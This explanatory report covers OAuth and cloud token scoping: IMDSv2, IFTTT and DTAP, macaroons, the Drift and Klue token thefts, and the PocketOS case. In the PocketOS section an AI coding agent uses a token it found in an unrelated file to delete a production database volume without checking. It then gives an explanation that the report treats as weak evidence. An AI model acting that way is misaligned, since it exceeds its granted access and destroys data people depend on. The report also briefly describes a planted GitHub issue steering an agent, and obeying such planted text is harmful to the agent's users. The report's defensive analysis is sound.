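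| Year | Servers that accept only IMDSv2 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% |
| 2023 | 21% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | About 50% |

The 2025 share is the newest available because Datadog's 2026 study does not update it. The figures describe Datadog's customers, who may not be typical of all AWS users.

Compatibility explains only part of the delay. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that 70 percent of servers had used only the new version in the previous two weeks, so their owners could have turned the old one off without breaking anything. Fewer than half as many servers had it turned off. A provider might still hesitate to force the change, because doing so could break the remaining 30 percent.

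Defaults made a clear difference. In the same study, 42 percent of servers started in the previous two weeks enforced IMDSv2, against 10 percent of those more than a year old. AWS had been making IMDSv2 the default in stages. Its *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) lists the change for a new version of its Linux operating system in March 2023, the quick-start option in its web console that November, and all newly released server types from mid-2024. AWS (2024) announced in March of that year that customers can also make IMDSv2 the default for all their new servers.

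This last setting is still optional, and a customer must choose it for each geographical region. According to AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances*, customers can also block the launch of any server that would accept the old version. Neither setting changes servers that are already running. Tafani-Dereeper found in 2025 that new servers, too, often accepted both versions. Six years after AWS introduced the safer version, its protection still depended heavily on decisions by individual customers.

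A provider can avoid this delay by changing the service for everyone, as the hosting company Railway did with its interface in 2026 after an AI agent deleted a customer's data. Google and Microsoft enforce protections similar to IMDSv2 by default, but this does not make their customers' roles any narrower. In Datadog's 2024 study, a third of Google Cloud's virtual servers had sensitive permissions, mostly because another default attached a broad identity to new servers. At AWS, 17.6 percent of servers had the kind of excessive access to data that Capital One's firewall had in 2019, such as permission to read every storage bucket in the account.

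Customers have since begun to adopt what Datadog calls a data perimeter, a set of rules that accept a credential only if the request comes from an expected account or network. A rule tied to Capital One's network would have stopped Thompson from using the firewall's credentials on her own computer, even with the broad role and the old metadata service. Datadog's 2026 study found that 55 percent of organizations on AWS had some such rule, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Most attach the rules to individual storage buckets, and only 2.3 percent use the main mechanism for applying them across all their accounts, so an overlooked bucket may have no perimeter.

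## IFTTT: tokens limited to a single rule

Trigger-action platforms are intermediaries that run simple rules connecting services with no direct link, such as "if the smoke alarm goes off, turn off the oven". IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", is one of the most popular, and Zapier and Microsoft Power Automate work in a similar way. While Capital One's firewall held credentials for one bank, a platform of this kind can hold credentials for millions of people at hundreds of services, so a single break-in can expose them all.

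To run the oven rule, IFTTT needs one token for the smoke alarm's online service and another for the oven's. It keeps both on its servers, so the rule works even when the user's phone is off. According to *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018), IFTTT had 11 million users and 54 million rules. An attacker who broke into IFTTT's servers could use all of those users' tokens, much as attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft's Drift service in 2025.

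### What IFTTT's tokens allowed

IFTTT tried to limit the danger by leaving risky operations out of its menus. For example, its Google Drive connection offered no way to delete a file. But Google checks only the token's scope, so a token could still allow operations that the menu left out. Fernandes and colleagues therefore compared the triggers and actions that IFTTT offered for a service with everything its token could do there. They could not intercept IFTTT's own tokens, which pass directly between servers, so they obtained tokens with the same scopes and tested those. The table shows their three examples. Particle makes small programmable chips that connect to the internet, and MyFox makes home security systems.

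| Service | What IFTTT's rules could do | What the token also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | Upload files, create or extend documents, add spreadsheet rows | Delete files, permanently delete old versions, change who has access to a file |
| Particle | Monitor a chip, publish an event, call a function | Replace the chip's software, rename the chip or remove it from the account |
| MyFox | Arm or disarm the alarm | Stop camera recording, turn on heaters, switch devices on or off |

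An earlier version of the study, *Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017), examined 24 of IFTTT's "channels", its connections to individual services, in depth and reported that 18 of them (75 percent) were overprivileged. IFTTT offered 297 channels in April 2016, but the researchers could test only 69 from outside. From these they chose all 16 that controlled physical devices and eight popular others. Ten of the 16 were overprivileged, as were all eight others.

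The researchers built a tool that called 941 functions at these services, once with a valid token and once with a deliberately corrupted one. They did not have suitable inputs for so many functions, so the tool sent random ones, which meant a call could fail even with a valid token. They compared the two error messages to judge whether the valid token had passed the permission check, and excluded any function that IFTTT might need for a trigger or action, so 18 is a conservative count. The overprivileged channels could call an average of 26 functions they did not need.

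The 2018 paper omits this survey and presents Google Drive, Particle and MyFox as a case study. It reports overprivileged tokens "in all cases", but this refers only to the case study and is not a new estimate of 100 percent. Fernandes and colleagues explain that they did not aim to be exhaustive, because overprivilege was already a known problem with OAuth.

The 75 percent figure counts only functions that no IFTTT rule could use. It leaves out the milder excess of access to functions that some rule could use but the user's own rules don't. A rule needed one trigger and one action, while the average channel offered 3.5 triggers and two actions. A user with a single rule had therefore usually given IFTTT more access than the rule needed, even if the token allowed exactly the triggers and actions that IFTTT offered.

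### Why the tokens were so broad

One cause was the services' coarse scopes. Of the 128 services whose authorization requests Fernandes and colleagues recorded, 107 used a generic or empty scope, or one named "ifttt". MyFox had no scopes, so IFTTT could not have requested less than full access. At 122 of the 128 services, users could only accept or refuse the whole request.

The other cause was that IFTTT wanted to ask users for authorization only once. It requests authorization when a user connects a channel, before it knows which rules the user will create. It therefore requests enough access for every rule it supports, and possibly for features it may add later. A separate token for each rule would avoid this, but users would have to log in and approve a request for every new rule. Finer scopes at the services would not by themselves solve this problem.

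### A token for each rule, without more prompts

Fernandes and colleagues built the Decentralized Trigger-Action Platform (DTAP), which gives each rule its own tokens without extra prompts. They assumed that an attacker might control the platform's servers, so they split the platform into an app on each user's phone, which the user has to trust, and a cloud service that runs the rules, which nobody has to trust. Someone other than the cloud's operator has to write the app.

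For example, a rule might email each new item on a shopping list to x@y.com. The user first connects the shopping-list service and the email service through the app, logging in and approving access once for each. Each service gives the app a *transfer token*, which the app can exchange for narrower tokens without asking the user again. A transfer token is powerful, so the app keeps it on the phone and never sends it to the cloud.

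The user then selects the trigger and the action in the app, which treats each click as authorization for that one function. The app sends the first transfer token to the shopping-list service and requests a *rule-specific token*. This token can only be used to have the service report new items to the cloud's address. The service also returns a certificate that others can use to check its signatures.

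Next, the app sends the email service the second transfer token, the shopping-list service's certificate, the name of the trigger, the user's ID at the shopping-list service, and the exact function and arguments for the email. The email service records these details and issues a second rule-specific token tied to them. The app gives both rule-specific tokens to the cloud, which can then run the rule without the phone.

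When the user adds soap to the list, the shopping-list service sends the cloud a signed message. It contains the new item, the time, a period of validity, the name of the trigger and the user's ID. The cloud forwards the message to the email service, along with the second rule-specific token. The email service checks that:

- the shopping-list service really signed the message;
- the message has not expired and is newer than the last one from that service;
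- the trigger and the user match those that the app registered;
- the function and its arguments match too.

It sends the email only after that. An attacker who controls the cloud could not send the list to a different address or send anything before the user added an item. Changing "soap" to something else would invalidate the signature.

A rule-specific token fixes the function and its arguments in advance, so it is closer to Hardy's capability than a token for forty GitHub repositories is.

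Some rules also need the cloud to test a condition. If a weather service reports only the current temperature, the cloud has to check whether it is above 80 degrees, and a compromised cloud could ignore the result. In DTAP, the app registers the condition with the service that carries out the action, and that service tests the condition against the signed temperature reading.

### What the design costs and leaves open

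Fernandes and colleagues tested DTAP with a to-do list and an email service of their own, and compared it with a simplified copy of IFTTT. DTAP added less than 15 milliseconds to each run of a rule. It reduced throughput by 2.5 percent, from 96.5 to 94.0 requests per second, but this difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either measurement. Each rule needed about 3.5 kilobytes of extra storage. Developers of a service would have to add one line of code for each function they wanted to protect.

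The main obstacle is that IFTTT cannot introduce rule-specific tokens alone, because the shopping-list and email services have to issue and check them. IFTTT's users depend on hundreds of services, each of which would have to adopt the new tokens, whereas Capital One's customers depended on one bank and one cloud provider. Fernandes and colleagues suggest putting a proxy in front of services that have not yet adopted the new tokens, to translate between them and the old ones. The proxy would hold broad access, so it would need as much protection as the service behind it.

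DTAP also does not hide data from the cloud. An attacker who compromised the cloud could read every item sent from the shopping list to the email service, though not data that the user's rules never request. The attacker could also stop rules from running.

DTAP also does not protect against a compromised online service. An attacker who controlled the shopping-list service could sign false items, and one who controlled the email service could skip the checks. In the formula for expected loss, DTAP reduces D_intermediary, the damage from a break-in at the intermediary, but does not change the upstream term.

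The signed message proves that a trigger occurred, but not that its content is harmless. If the triage agent had a DTAP token, a planted issue on GitHub would count as a genuine new issue. The token might still limit the agent to adding a label to that issue, but it could not specify which label in advance, because the agent has to choose it.

### Sending the platform less data

*Practical Data Access Minimization in Trigger-Action Platforms* (Chen, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022) addressed the data that passes through the platform. Its experiments showed that the platforms had still not fixed the overprivileged tokens that Fernandes and colleagues had reported, and that services sent IFTTT more data than its rules used. For example, a rule might post the sender and subject of a bank's emails to Slack, a workplace chat service, but only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. IFTTT would also receive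 the text of each email, and emails that arrived outside those hours.

The minTAP system adds a browser extension that works out which data each rule needs when the user creates the rule. The extension signs a list of these data together with the rule's settings, and stores the list and signature in the rule at IFTTT. When IFTTT asks an email service for new messages, it has to send both. The service checks the signature and blanks out everything that is not on the list. IFTTT's token doesn't work without a valid signature, so even a broad token can read only the data that the user's rules need.

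A list made in advance cannot account for the time of day. When a rule contains code, such as the office-hours condition, the email service can run a modified copy of that code in isolation before sending any data. If the rule would do nothing, the service sends no data.

Chen and colleagues evaluated minTAP on 34,419 public IFTTT rules that used private data. minTAP removed a median of four pieces of data per rule. They classed about 61 percent of the removed data as highly sensitive, based on the name of each piece. This included message text, contact details and links to private files. Using the simple list reduced a test service's throughput by less than 20 percent, and running the code reduced it by less than 50 percent.

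minTAP works with IFTTT as it is, but each service that supplies data has to add some code. IFTTT still sees the sender and subject, because the rule uses them. minTAP also does not prevent a compromised platform from changing a rule's action, which is what DTAP is for, and Chen and colleagues expect the two to work well together.

Hiding even the necessary data takes more processing and network traffic. *Walnut* (Schoettler, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) split a platform between two cloud companies so that neither could read the data alone. Typical rules used 3.6 times as much processor time and 4.3 times as much network traffic as on an unprotected platform. For unusual rules that needed a more general method, these figures rose to 54 and 1,883 times.

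### Macaroons: tokens that the holder can narrow

DTAP's app has to request every narrower token from a service. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the *macaroon*, a token that its holder can narrow without asking anyone. The design uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short tag that nobody can compute without the key.

Suppose GitHub issued macaroons and the software team held one for all forty repositories. GitHub would have made its tag from an identifier and a secret key, K. The team could add two restrictions, which the design calls caveats, by using each tag as the key for the next:

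`tag0 = HMAC(K, identifier)`

`tag1 = HMAC(tag0, "repository = website")`

`tag2 = HMAC(tag1, "operation = add label")`

The team would give the agent the identifier, the two caveats and tag2, but not the earlier tags. GitHub could recompute the chain from K and check that the agent's request satisfied both caveats. The agent could add further caveats but could not remove one, because that would require an earlier tag, which nobody can compute from tag2.

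The team must narrow the token before the agent receives it. If the agent held the original macaroon and narrowed a copy for each call, an attacker could plant an issue that gets the agent to use the original instead. The service must also be able to check each caveat, so the holder can narrow a token only in ways the service supports.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, such as evidence that the user belongs to a certain group. In principle, an email service could use this to require proof that someone had added an item to a shopping list, much as DTAP does. Without such a caveat, or one that restricts where the token works, anyone who steals a macaroon can use it like any other bearer token, though it may permit very little.

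### Use with AI agents

In 2026, most designs that let AI agents pass on narrower tokens were proposals or prototypes. Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests tokens based on macaroons or on Biscuit, a similar format that uses public keys. In its example, a token for a Google Drive server lets an agent read one project's folder and do nothing else.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents a working prototype for agents that use MCP or delegate work to each other. Each agent in a chain can narrow the token before passing it on, and a token with a permission added back fails verification. With ordinary OAuth, only the authorization server can narrow a token's scopes. The prototype added 0.22 milliseconds to calls to an MCP server and rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests. Prakash chose Biscuit over macaroons for these chains because any service that can verify a macaroon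 must hold its secret key, and so could forge one.

Several people have proposed standards to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. One proposal, Niyikiza's *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026), is still a draft in its June 2026 version. On the mailing list where Niyikiza presented it, Madden (2026) asked why agents could not use macaroons, and pointed out that the broader tokens earlier in the chain stay valid, so an agent with a narrow token might use one of those instead. A macaroon avoids this by dropping the earlier tag. Niyikiza (2026) replied that the protocol assumes agents do not share their private keys. A second draft, *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), followed in September and is intended to converge with the first.

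Macaroons are in commercial use. Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, adopted them because its earlier tokens were "much too powerful", according to its *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* (2024). The company reported in *Our Best Customers Are Now Robots* (April 2025) that AI agents had become important users of its platform, but this does not show that those agents narrow their tokens. The company SatGate promotes macaroons for AI agents in *Macaroon Tokens vs API Keys for AI Agents* (2026), but gives no figures for their use.

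Fly.io's experience suggests that people seldom narrow tokens by hand. *Operationalizing Macaroons* (March 2025) reports that the company's customers "don't really take advantage of token features". Fly.io's own software narrows tokens far more often. For example, it can lock a token to one machine so that a thief who copies it cannot use it elsewhere. DTAP and minTAP also leave this work to software, which can derive the permission from the rule the user has just created. But an AI agent's user usually supplies only a goal, which does not list the operations it requires.

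## Salesloft Drift, 2025: the same stolen tokens, different damage

Fernandes and colleagues designed DTAP to limit what an attacker could do after taking over an intermediary. In August 2025, attackers who had broken into one such intermediary, Drift, used its tokens against hundreds of companies in less than two weeks. Drift was an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft that businesses put on their websites to answer visitors. Many had connected it to Salesforce, an online service where companies keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

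### How the attackers used the tokens

The intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account as early as March 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. They later got into Drift's AWS systems and obtained its customers' tokens. Salesloft had not explained how they did either.

Google's security researchers report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that from August 8 until at least August 18, the attackers used the tokens to count and copy records in customers' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the copies for passwords and for keys to other services, such as AWS. The tokens were valid, so the attackers got the records without exploiting any vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all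 of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

*Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) reports that Google later knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Not all of them lost data. CyberScoop includes Okta among the more than 700 customers that the attackers targeted, but Okta lost none.

### Four outcomes

Okta, which sells software for managing logins, had set its Salesforce account to accept calls only from listed network addresses, the numbers that identify where on the internet a call comes from. The attackers tried a stolen Drift token on that account, but the attempt failed because it came from an unlisted address, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025).

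Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, fared worse. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the theft from its logs. An intruder first logged in with the stolen credential on August 12. Over the next few days they listed the kinds of records in the account, counted several of them and checked how many calls Salesforce would allow. On August 17 they exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then tried to hide the export by deleting the job. Customers had pasted credentials into some of those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them.

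Zscaler, another security company, had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons but left the token active, planning to retire it by the end of August. The attackers used the token to take customers' contact details, license information and the text of some support cases.

Some customers had also connected Drift to their email. On August 9, the attackers used the tokens for those connections to read messages in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's email and office service for businesses. Larsen and colleagues write that the attackers could have reached only the accounts connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company.

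These outcomes can be compared because the same attackers used tokens from the same vendor in the same month. Okta's evidence is the most direct, since its logs recorded both the attempt and the reason it failed. It is harder to judge how much address lists would have reduced losses across all 700 organizations, because nobody assigned the lists at random and a company that makes one probably takes other precautions too. In its account, Okta also does not specify what its token could have read, so the size of the loss it avoided is unknown.

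Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that the attackers made a short burst of attempts, apparently with a single script, then stopped. They had hundreds of other tokens to try and little reason to look for a way around Okta's list. Someone targeting Okta alone might have tried harder. The Google Workspace case is an even weaker comparison because it involved a different service and different data.

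### Limits on where a token works, and for whom

The stolen Google Workspace tokens worked for the thieves, but only on the connected accounts. Okta's token may have allowed much more, but it did not work from the thieves' computers. In the formula for expected loss, limiting what a token can do lowers D_intermediary, as DTAP does. Limiting where or by whom a token can be used lowers p_intermediary, if p_intermediary means the chance that a break-in produces tokens the thief can use. A thief who gets past a limit of this second kind can still do everything the token allows.

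Lists of allowed IP addresses suit integrations because, as Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* points out, a program usually calls from a fairly fixed range of addresses, while people move around. A list doesn't stop a thief who sends calls through the vendor's own servers, since those have to be on it. A list can also be too broad. Drift ran on AWS, and the attackers made their early visits to Cloudflare's data from an AWS address of their own, so a list that admitted every AWS address would have let them in.

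The intruder at Cloudflare explored for five days before exporting the data, so an access token that expired within an hour would have interrupted them if they couldn't renew it. But the attackers also had refresh tokens, which let them renew their access. Even without those, an intruder who had only an hour might have exported the data at once. Foulger describes another victim where the login, the export request and an attempt to delete the evidence all took place within one minute.

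Services can make stolen refresh tokens less useful through *rotation*, which means replacing a refresh token and canceling the old one each time the vendor uses it. A thief's copy stops working the next time the vendor refreshes. If the thief uses the copy first, the vendor's token stops working instead, which breaks the integration but may expose the theft. Services can also cancel refresh tokens left unused for a set period. A 30-day limit might have canceled Zscaler's abandoned token in time, depending on when Drift last used it. Neither measure helps much while the thief can keep collecting new tokens from the vendor's servers.

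The two current ways to make a *sender-constrained token* are DPoP and mutual TLS, according to WorkOS's *Sender-constrained tokens* (2026). DPoP ties the token to a private key held by the client. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections, and normally only the server uses a certificate to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server ties the token to the client's certificate, and the upstream service accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate.

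DPoP puts the proof in each request instead of in the connection. The client creates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. For each request, the client signs a short statement giving the request's type, destination and time. The service checks the signature against the public key. It can also require the statement to include a random value it has just issued, so nobody can prepare statements in advance.

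Both methods fail if the thief copies the private key along with the token. Keeping the key in hardware that never releases it prevents copying, but a thief who can run programs on the vendor's server may still be able to make the hardware sign requests. Bradbury told CyberScoop that DPoP could have avoided the central problem in the Drift attack, but that depends on where Drift would have kept its keys. The attackers had been inside Drift's systems at AWS and could probably have taken the keys too if they had been stored next to the tokens.

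The table compares these limits with narrower data access, assuming each is the only limit in place. "Full access" means everything the token allows.

| Limit | Thief copied tokens only | Thief copied tokens and keys | Thief runs programs on the vendor's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict address list | None | None | Full access |
| Short-lived token, no refresh token stolen | Full access until it expires | Full access until it expires | Full access while the thief remains |
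| Sender-constrained token | None | Full access | Full access |
| Narrower data access | Permitted data only | Permitted data only | Permitted data only |

### What narrower data access would have saved

Narrowing a client's data access is the only restriction that helps no matter where the thief connects from, but how much it helps depends on what data the client needs. Cloudflare's stolen credential evidently gave access to more than support cases, because the intruder also counted accounts and contacts and queried the list of users. Removing that extra access would have done little to reduce the damage, since the intruder exported only the cases.

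Whether narrower permissions could have prevented the loss therefore depends on whether Drift needed to read support cases. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it. If Drift only had to open a new case for each visitor, permission to create cases without reading them would have prevented the whole export. If it also had to look up returning customers' earlier cases, it needed permission to read every case, because any customer might return, and that permission would have been enough for the attacker to export them all.

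Finer rules could still have helped. A chat agent might need to read only open cases, or one customer's cases at a time, and it has no obvious need to export every case in three minutes. A cap on the total exported in a day would limit thieves more than a cap on each request, which they can get around by sending more requests. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) reports that Salesforce already returns at most 2,000 records per request, and that the thieves in the later Klue attack kept requesting the next batch. DTAP's rule-specific tokens would suit a fixed task, such as opening a case when a visitor leaves a message, but not a lookup that depends on the conversation.

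Credentials in the stolen text could have spread the damage beyond Salesforce. If a customer had pasted an API token into a support case, anyone who could read the case might have been able to use the token to change that customer's Cloudflare settings. The attackers were clearly interested in such tokens. On August 9, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tested a Cloudflare customer's token, which turned out to be invalid. They had found it elsewhere, possibly in another Drift customer's data.

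Cloudflare found the 104 tokens by searching the cases for known patterns and random-looking strings. A company could run the same search on every case as it arrives and remove any credentials it finds. This would reduce the harm from a theft without taking away anything a chat agent needs.

### Why many customers had no address list

Drift had published its IP addresses before the attack, and Salesforce let customers accept calls only from listed addresses. But CyberScoop reports that many companies do not set such limits because the work is manual, often laborious, and needs help from every vendor involved. Bradbury said it could take days or weeks of testing and investigation. Testing matters because a list that omits one of the vendor's addresses can break the integration.

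Okta restricted access for its employees as well as its programs, so it also had to route all employees through a private network with known addresses. It would like to apply the same control to all its online services, but writes that many providers do not offer it. DPoP is even harder for a customer to adopt alone, because a developer has to set it up for both the client and the service that receives the calls, according to *Configure sender constraining*, a page in the documentation for Auth0, Okta's login service for developers.

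Many companies relied on questionnaires about their vendors' security instead. Sam Curry, Zscaler's security chief, said Salesloft had passed his company's questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. He said the attack's lessons included limiting the addresses from which a token can be used and replacing tokens more often.

### Later thefts

A similar theft followed within months. Gainsight makes customer-relationship software that, like Drift, connects to Salesforce. Attackers used that connection to read Salesforce customers' data between October 23 and November 19, 2025, according to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, a notice from the body that oversees American brokerage firms. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports that the attackers got in with secrets stolen in the Drift campaign. If so, credentials in one vendor's stolen data helped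 them reach the next vendor's customers. The attackers claimed hundreds of victims, while Gainsight's *Supporting our customers and community* said "only a handful" of customers were known to have had data affected. Gainsight, like Drift, had already published the addresses its software used.

A token limited to one person's account can still give an attacker access to much more than that account. In March 2026, an attacker used a token stolen from Context.ai, a maker of AI software, to enter the Google Workspace account of an employee at Vercel, a web hosting company. The attacker then moved into Vercel's internal systems, which Trend Micro lists as confirmed. The Drift attackers likewise reached only connected email accounts, but how well such a limit contains the damage depends on what the account's owner can reach.

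Klue, whose software gives sales teams information about competitors, suffered a similar attack in June 2026. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, an attacker used a compromised GitHub token to add code to the service that handles Klue's connections to other companies. The code collected customers' access and refresh tokens. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that several security companies, including Huntress, Recorded Future and Tanium, said they were affected. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales communications.

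Klue is close to the worst case in the table, because the attacker had code running on the vendor's servers. That code could probably have collected or used private keys too. But Datadog Security Labs lists four outside IP addresses that belonged to the attackers and advises victims to look for them in their Salesforce logs. If the calls came from those addresses, a strict list of allowed addresses would have stopped them. The attackers could perhaps have sent their calls through Klue's servers instead, but they had no need to where there was no such list.

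Narrower permissions also had some effect in the Klue attack. Some of the attackers' queries failed because the account lacked permission to read a table. The attackers also took data from Gong, a sales software company whose service Klue connected to. Gong's *Klue Security Incident* lists users' names, job titles and email addresses among the data taken. The attackers had less time than in the Drift campaign. Salesforce warned Klue the day after the theft began, and Klue replaced the stolen credentials that morning.

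Such thefts also happen outside Salesforce. In September 2026, attackers stole a key from Ribon, an app connected to the online shop of the drinks retailer Master of Malt. Heaton (2026) reports in *Master of Malt was not hacked* that they read customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses over four days. They did not get passwords or payment details, which the retailer said it kept in a separate system.

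### Changes since the Drift attack

Salesforce now requires some of these limits for partners' apps used by more than two customers. *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* requires refresh-token rotation, a 30-day idle limit, and a list of addresses from which the app may refresh its tokens. Each vendor makes one list for all its customers, which avoids much of the work Okta had to do itself.

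However, the list applies only when an app requests a new access token, so a thief can still use a stolen access token from anywhere until it expires. Datadog Security Labs saw attackers use refresh tokens in only some of the accounts affected by the Klue theft. In the others, the attackers apparently used only access tokens, and the required list would not have stopped them.

Vendors also adopted the rules slowly. Salesforce's documentation gives a deadline of May 11, 2026, but Lightico, whose software connects to Salesforce, told its customers that enforcement would come by June 25, two weeks after the Klue theft began. Docusign, which sells electronic signatures, was still introducing the limits in early August.

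Salesforce had planned to make customers restrict addresses too, which could have closed the gap. A user quoted in Semjonova's *Why Salesforce’s Security Push Feels So Disjointed* (2026) said Salesforce dropped that requirement partway through, after consultants had briefed their clients on it. Salesforce still strongly recommends the restriction and may require it later.

Other changes are meant to detect suspicious calls. Microsoft has improved a security product that monitors connected apps and scores their risk, according to SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026). Such tools have to act quickly when an export takes only minutes. At the victim where everything happened within one minute, monitoring software recommended disabling the account, but the customer's settings required a person to approve that first.

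Salesforce also blocks connections it considers high-risk, such as those through services that hide a user's location. This might have stopped many of the calls in the Drift campaign, because 18 of the 20 attack addresses that Larsen and colleagues list belonged to Tor, one such service. The other two were ordinary cloud addresses at AWS and DigitalOcean, which the attackers used to explore and export Cloudflare's data.

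## PocketOS and Railway, 2026: a token broader than its purpose

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent used a token it had come across during a routine task. No attacker was involved, unlike in the Drift and Klue campaigns, where thieves had to break into an intermediary before they could misuse anyone's tokens.

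### The deletion

PocketOS kept its system on the cloud host Railway in separate *environments*. The rental businesses used the production environment, and PocketOS tested changes in a staging environment. Jer Crane, the founder, described the events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, from the code editor Cursor, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in staging, it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database's files. It needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

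The agent sent one request containing the token and the volume's identifier. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. This took nine seconds. The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

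Railway eventually recovered the data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's April 27 announcement and reports that the recovery was apparently complete.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* calls this a detailed confession, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong. A language model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation, which may not match what caused the mistake. The agent quoted two rules it said it had broken. One was never to guess, and the other was not to run destructive commands in git,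 a program that tracks versions of code. The second rule did not cover this deletion, which went through Railway's API. The best evidence is the deletion request itself, which both Crane and Railway published.

Nobody had given the agent this token for its task. The agent could do anything allowed by any token in any file it could open, so even a careful list of the permissions PocketOS meant to give it would not have revealed the danger. Hiding the file from the agent would have prevented this deletion, however powerful the token was. But coding agents need to read many of a developer's files, and people forget where they have left tokens.

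### Two accounts of the same token

Crane had made the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for PocketOS's services. He wrote that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. He also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had full permissions.

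Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The reply lists four levels of access: an account, a workspace (a team's group of projects), a single project, and OAuth permissions for outside applications. PocketOS's token had the broadest level, the whole account. Abdelwahab writes that the right level existed, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" led to a token with too much access.

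A project token works in only one environment, so Crane was wrong that tokens could not be limited by environment. He was right that they could not be limited by operation, since no token that a developer could create by hand was restricted to domain operations.

It is also doubtful that a project token could have done the job. In the support thread *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain*, seanbnu asked why a command to attach a custom domain failed. Another user replied that project tokens cannot attach custom domains, which require account-level permissions. The reply is unofficial and may be mistaken. If it is correct, Crane could not simply have picked a narrower token for the purpose.

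### Limits by resource and limits by operation

Permissions can limit which resources a client can act on, such as one project or environment, and which operations it can perform on them. Railway's account, workspace and project tokens differ mainly in which resources they cover.

A project token for staging would probably have prevented the deletion, because Railway's *Public API* states that such a token works only for requests to its own environment. This is less certain if the two environments shared a volume identifier, a possibility the agent raised in its explanation. But Crane's token was for domains, and a company's public web addresses normally lead to production, so the task would probably have required a project token for production, which could have deleted the same volume. In September 2026, the customer 0xsikipon reported in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that project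 tokens can create and delete volumes but not rename them, so the customer would have needed a broader token to rename one.

Railway's OAuth permissions come closer to limiting which operations a client can perform. An application can request viewer, member or administrator access, and the user picks the workspaces or projects it applies to, according to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*. Members can create volumes and configure services but cannot delete services, volumes or projects, according to *Feedback*, Railway's page on its roles. An application with member access to production therefore should not have been able to delete the volume.

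The table applies these rules to the request that the agent sent. The last row is a token that Railway does not offer.

| Credential | Would it have stopped this deletion? | Volumes it could still delete |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | No | Any that its owner can delete |
| Workspace token | No, if production was in that workspace | Any in the workspace |
| Project token for production | No | Any in production |
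| Project token for staging | Probably | Any in staging |
| OAuth, member access | Yes | None |
| Token for domains only | Yes | None |

Even with member access, an agent could reach the data indirectly. Members can manage a project's variables, which on Railway can include a database's address and password. An agent that read those could connect to the database and delete its contents without touching the volume. How much a limit on operations protects therefore depends on what the permitted operations reveal as well as what they change. The domain token would not allow this indirect access, although it could still be used to take PocketOS's services off their web addresses.

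OAuth would have been an awkward choice for Crane, because Railway designed its OAuth support for applications that act on behalf of users, and a developer who wants a token for a script normally creates one by hand. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a Railway employee told brezzy1337 that an OAuth token needs administrator access to delete a service, but that personal tokens, which users create by hand, "bypass that check entirely". A personal token still cannot do anything that its owner's role does not allow.

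That last rule suggests a workaround. PocketOS could have opened a second Railway account and invited it to one project as an editor. Railway's *Project Members* states that editors can change project settings but cannot take destructive actions such as deleting services. An account token made there should have the same limits, restricting both the resources it can reach and the operations it can perform. However, the company would have to maintain an extra account for each combination of permissions it wanted, and an editor can still do much more than manage domains.

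### What Railway has changed

Railway offered the same token types in December 2026 as in April. A developer still gets an account token by selecting "No workspace", which sounds as if it gives less access but actually gives the most. The documentation now describes the account token as having the broadest scope and tells developers not to share it. Railway's *Access groups* also advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access.

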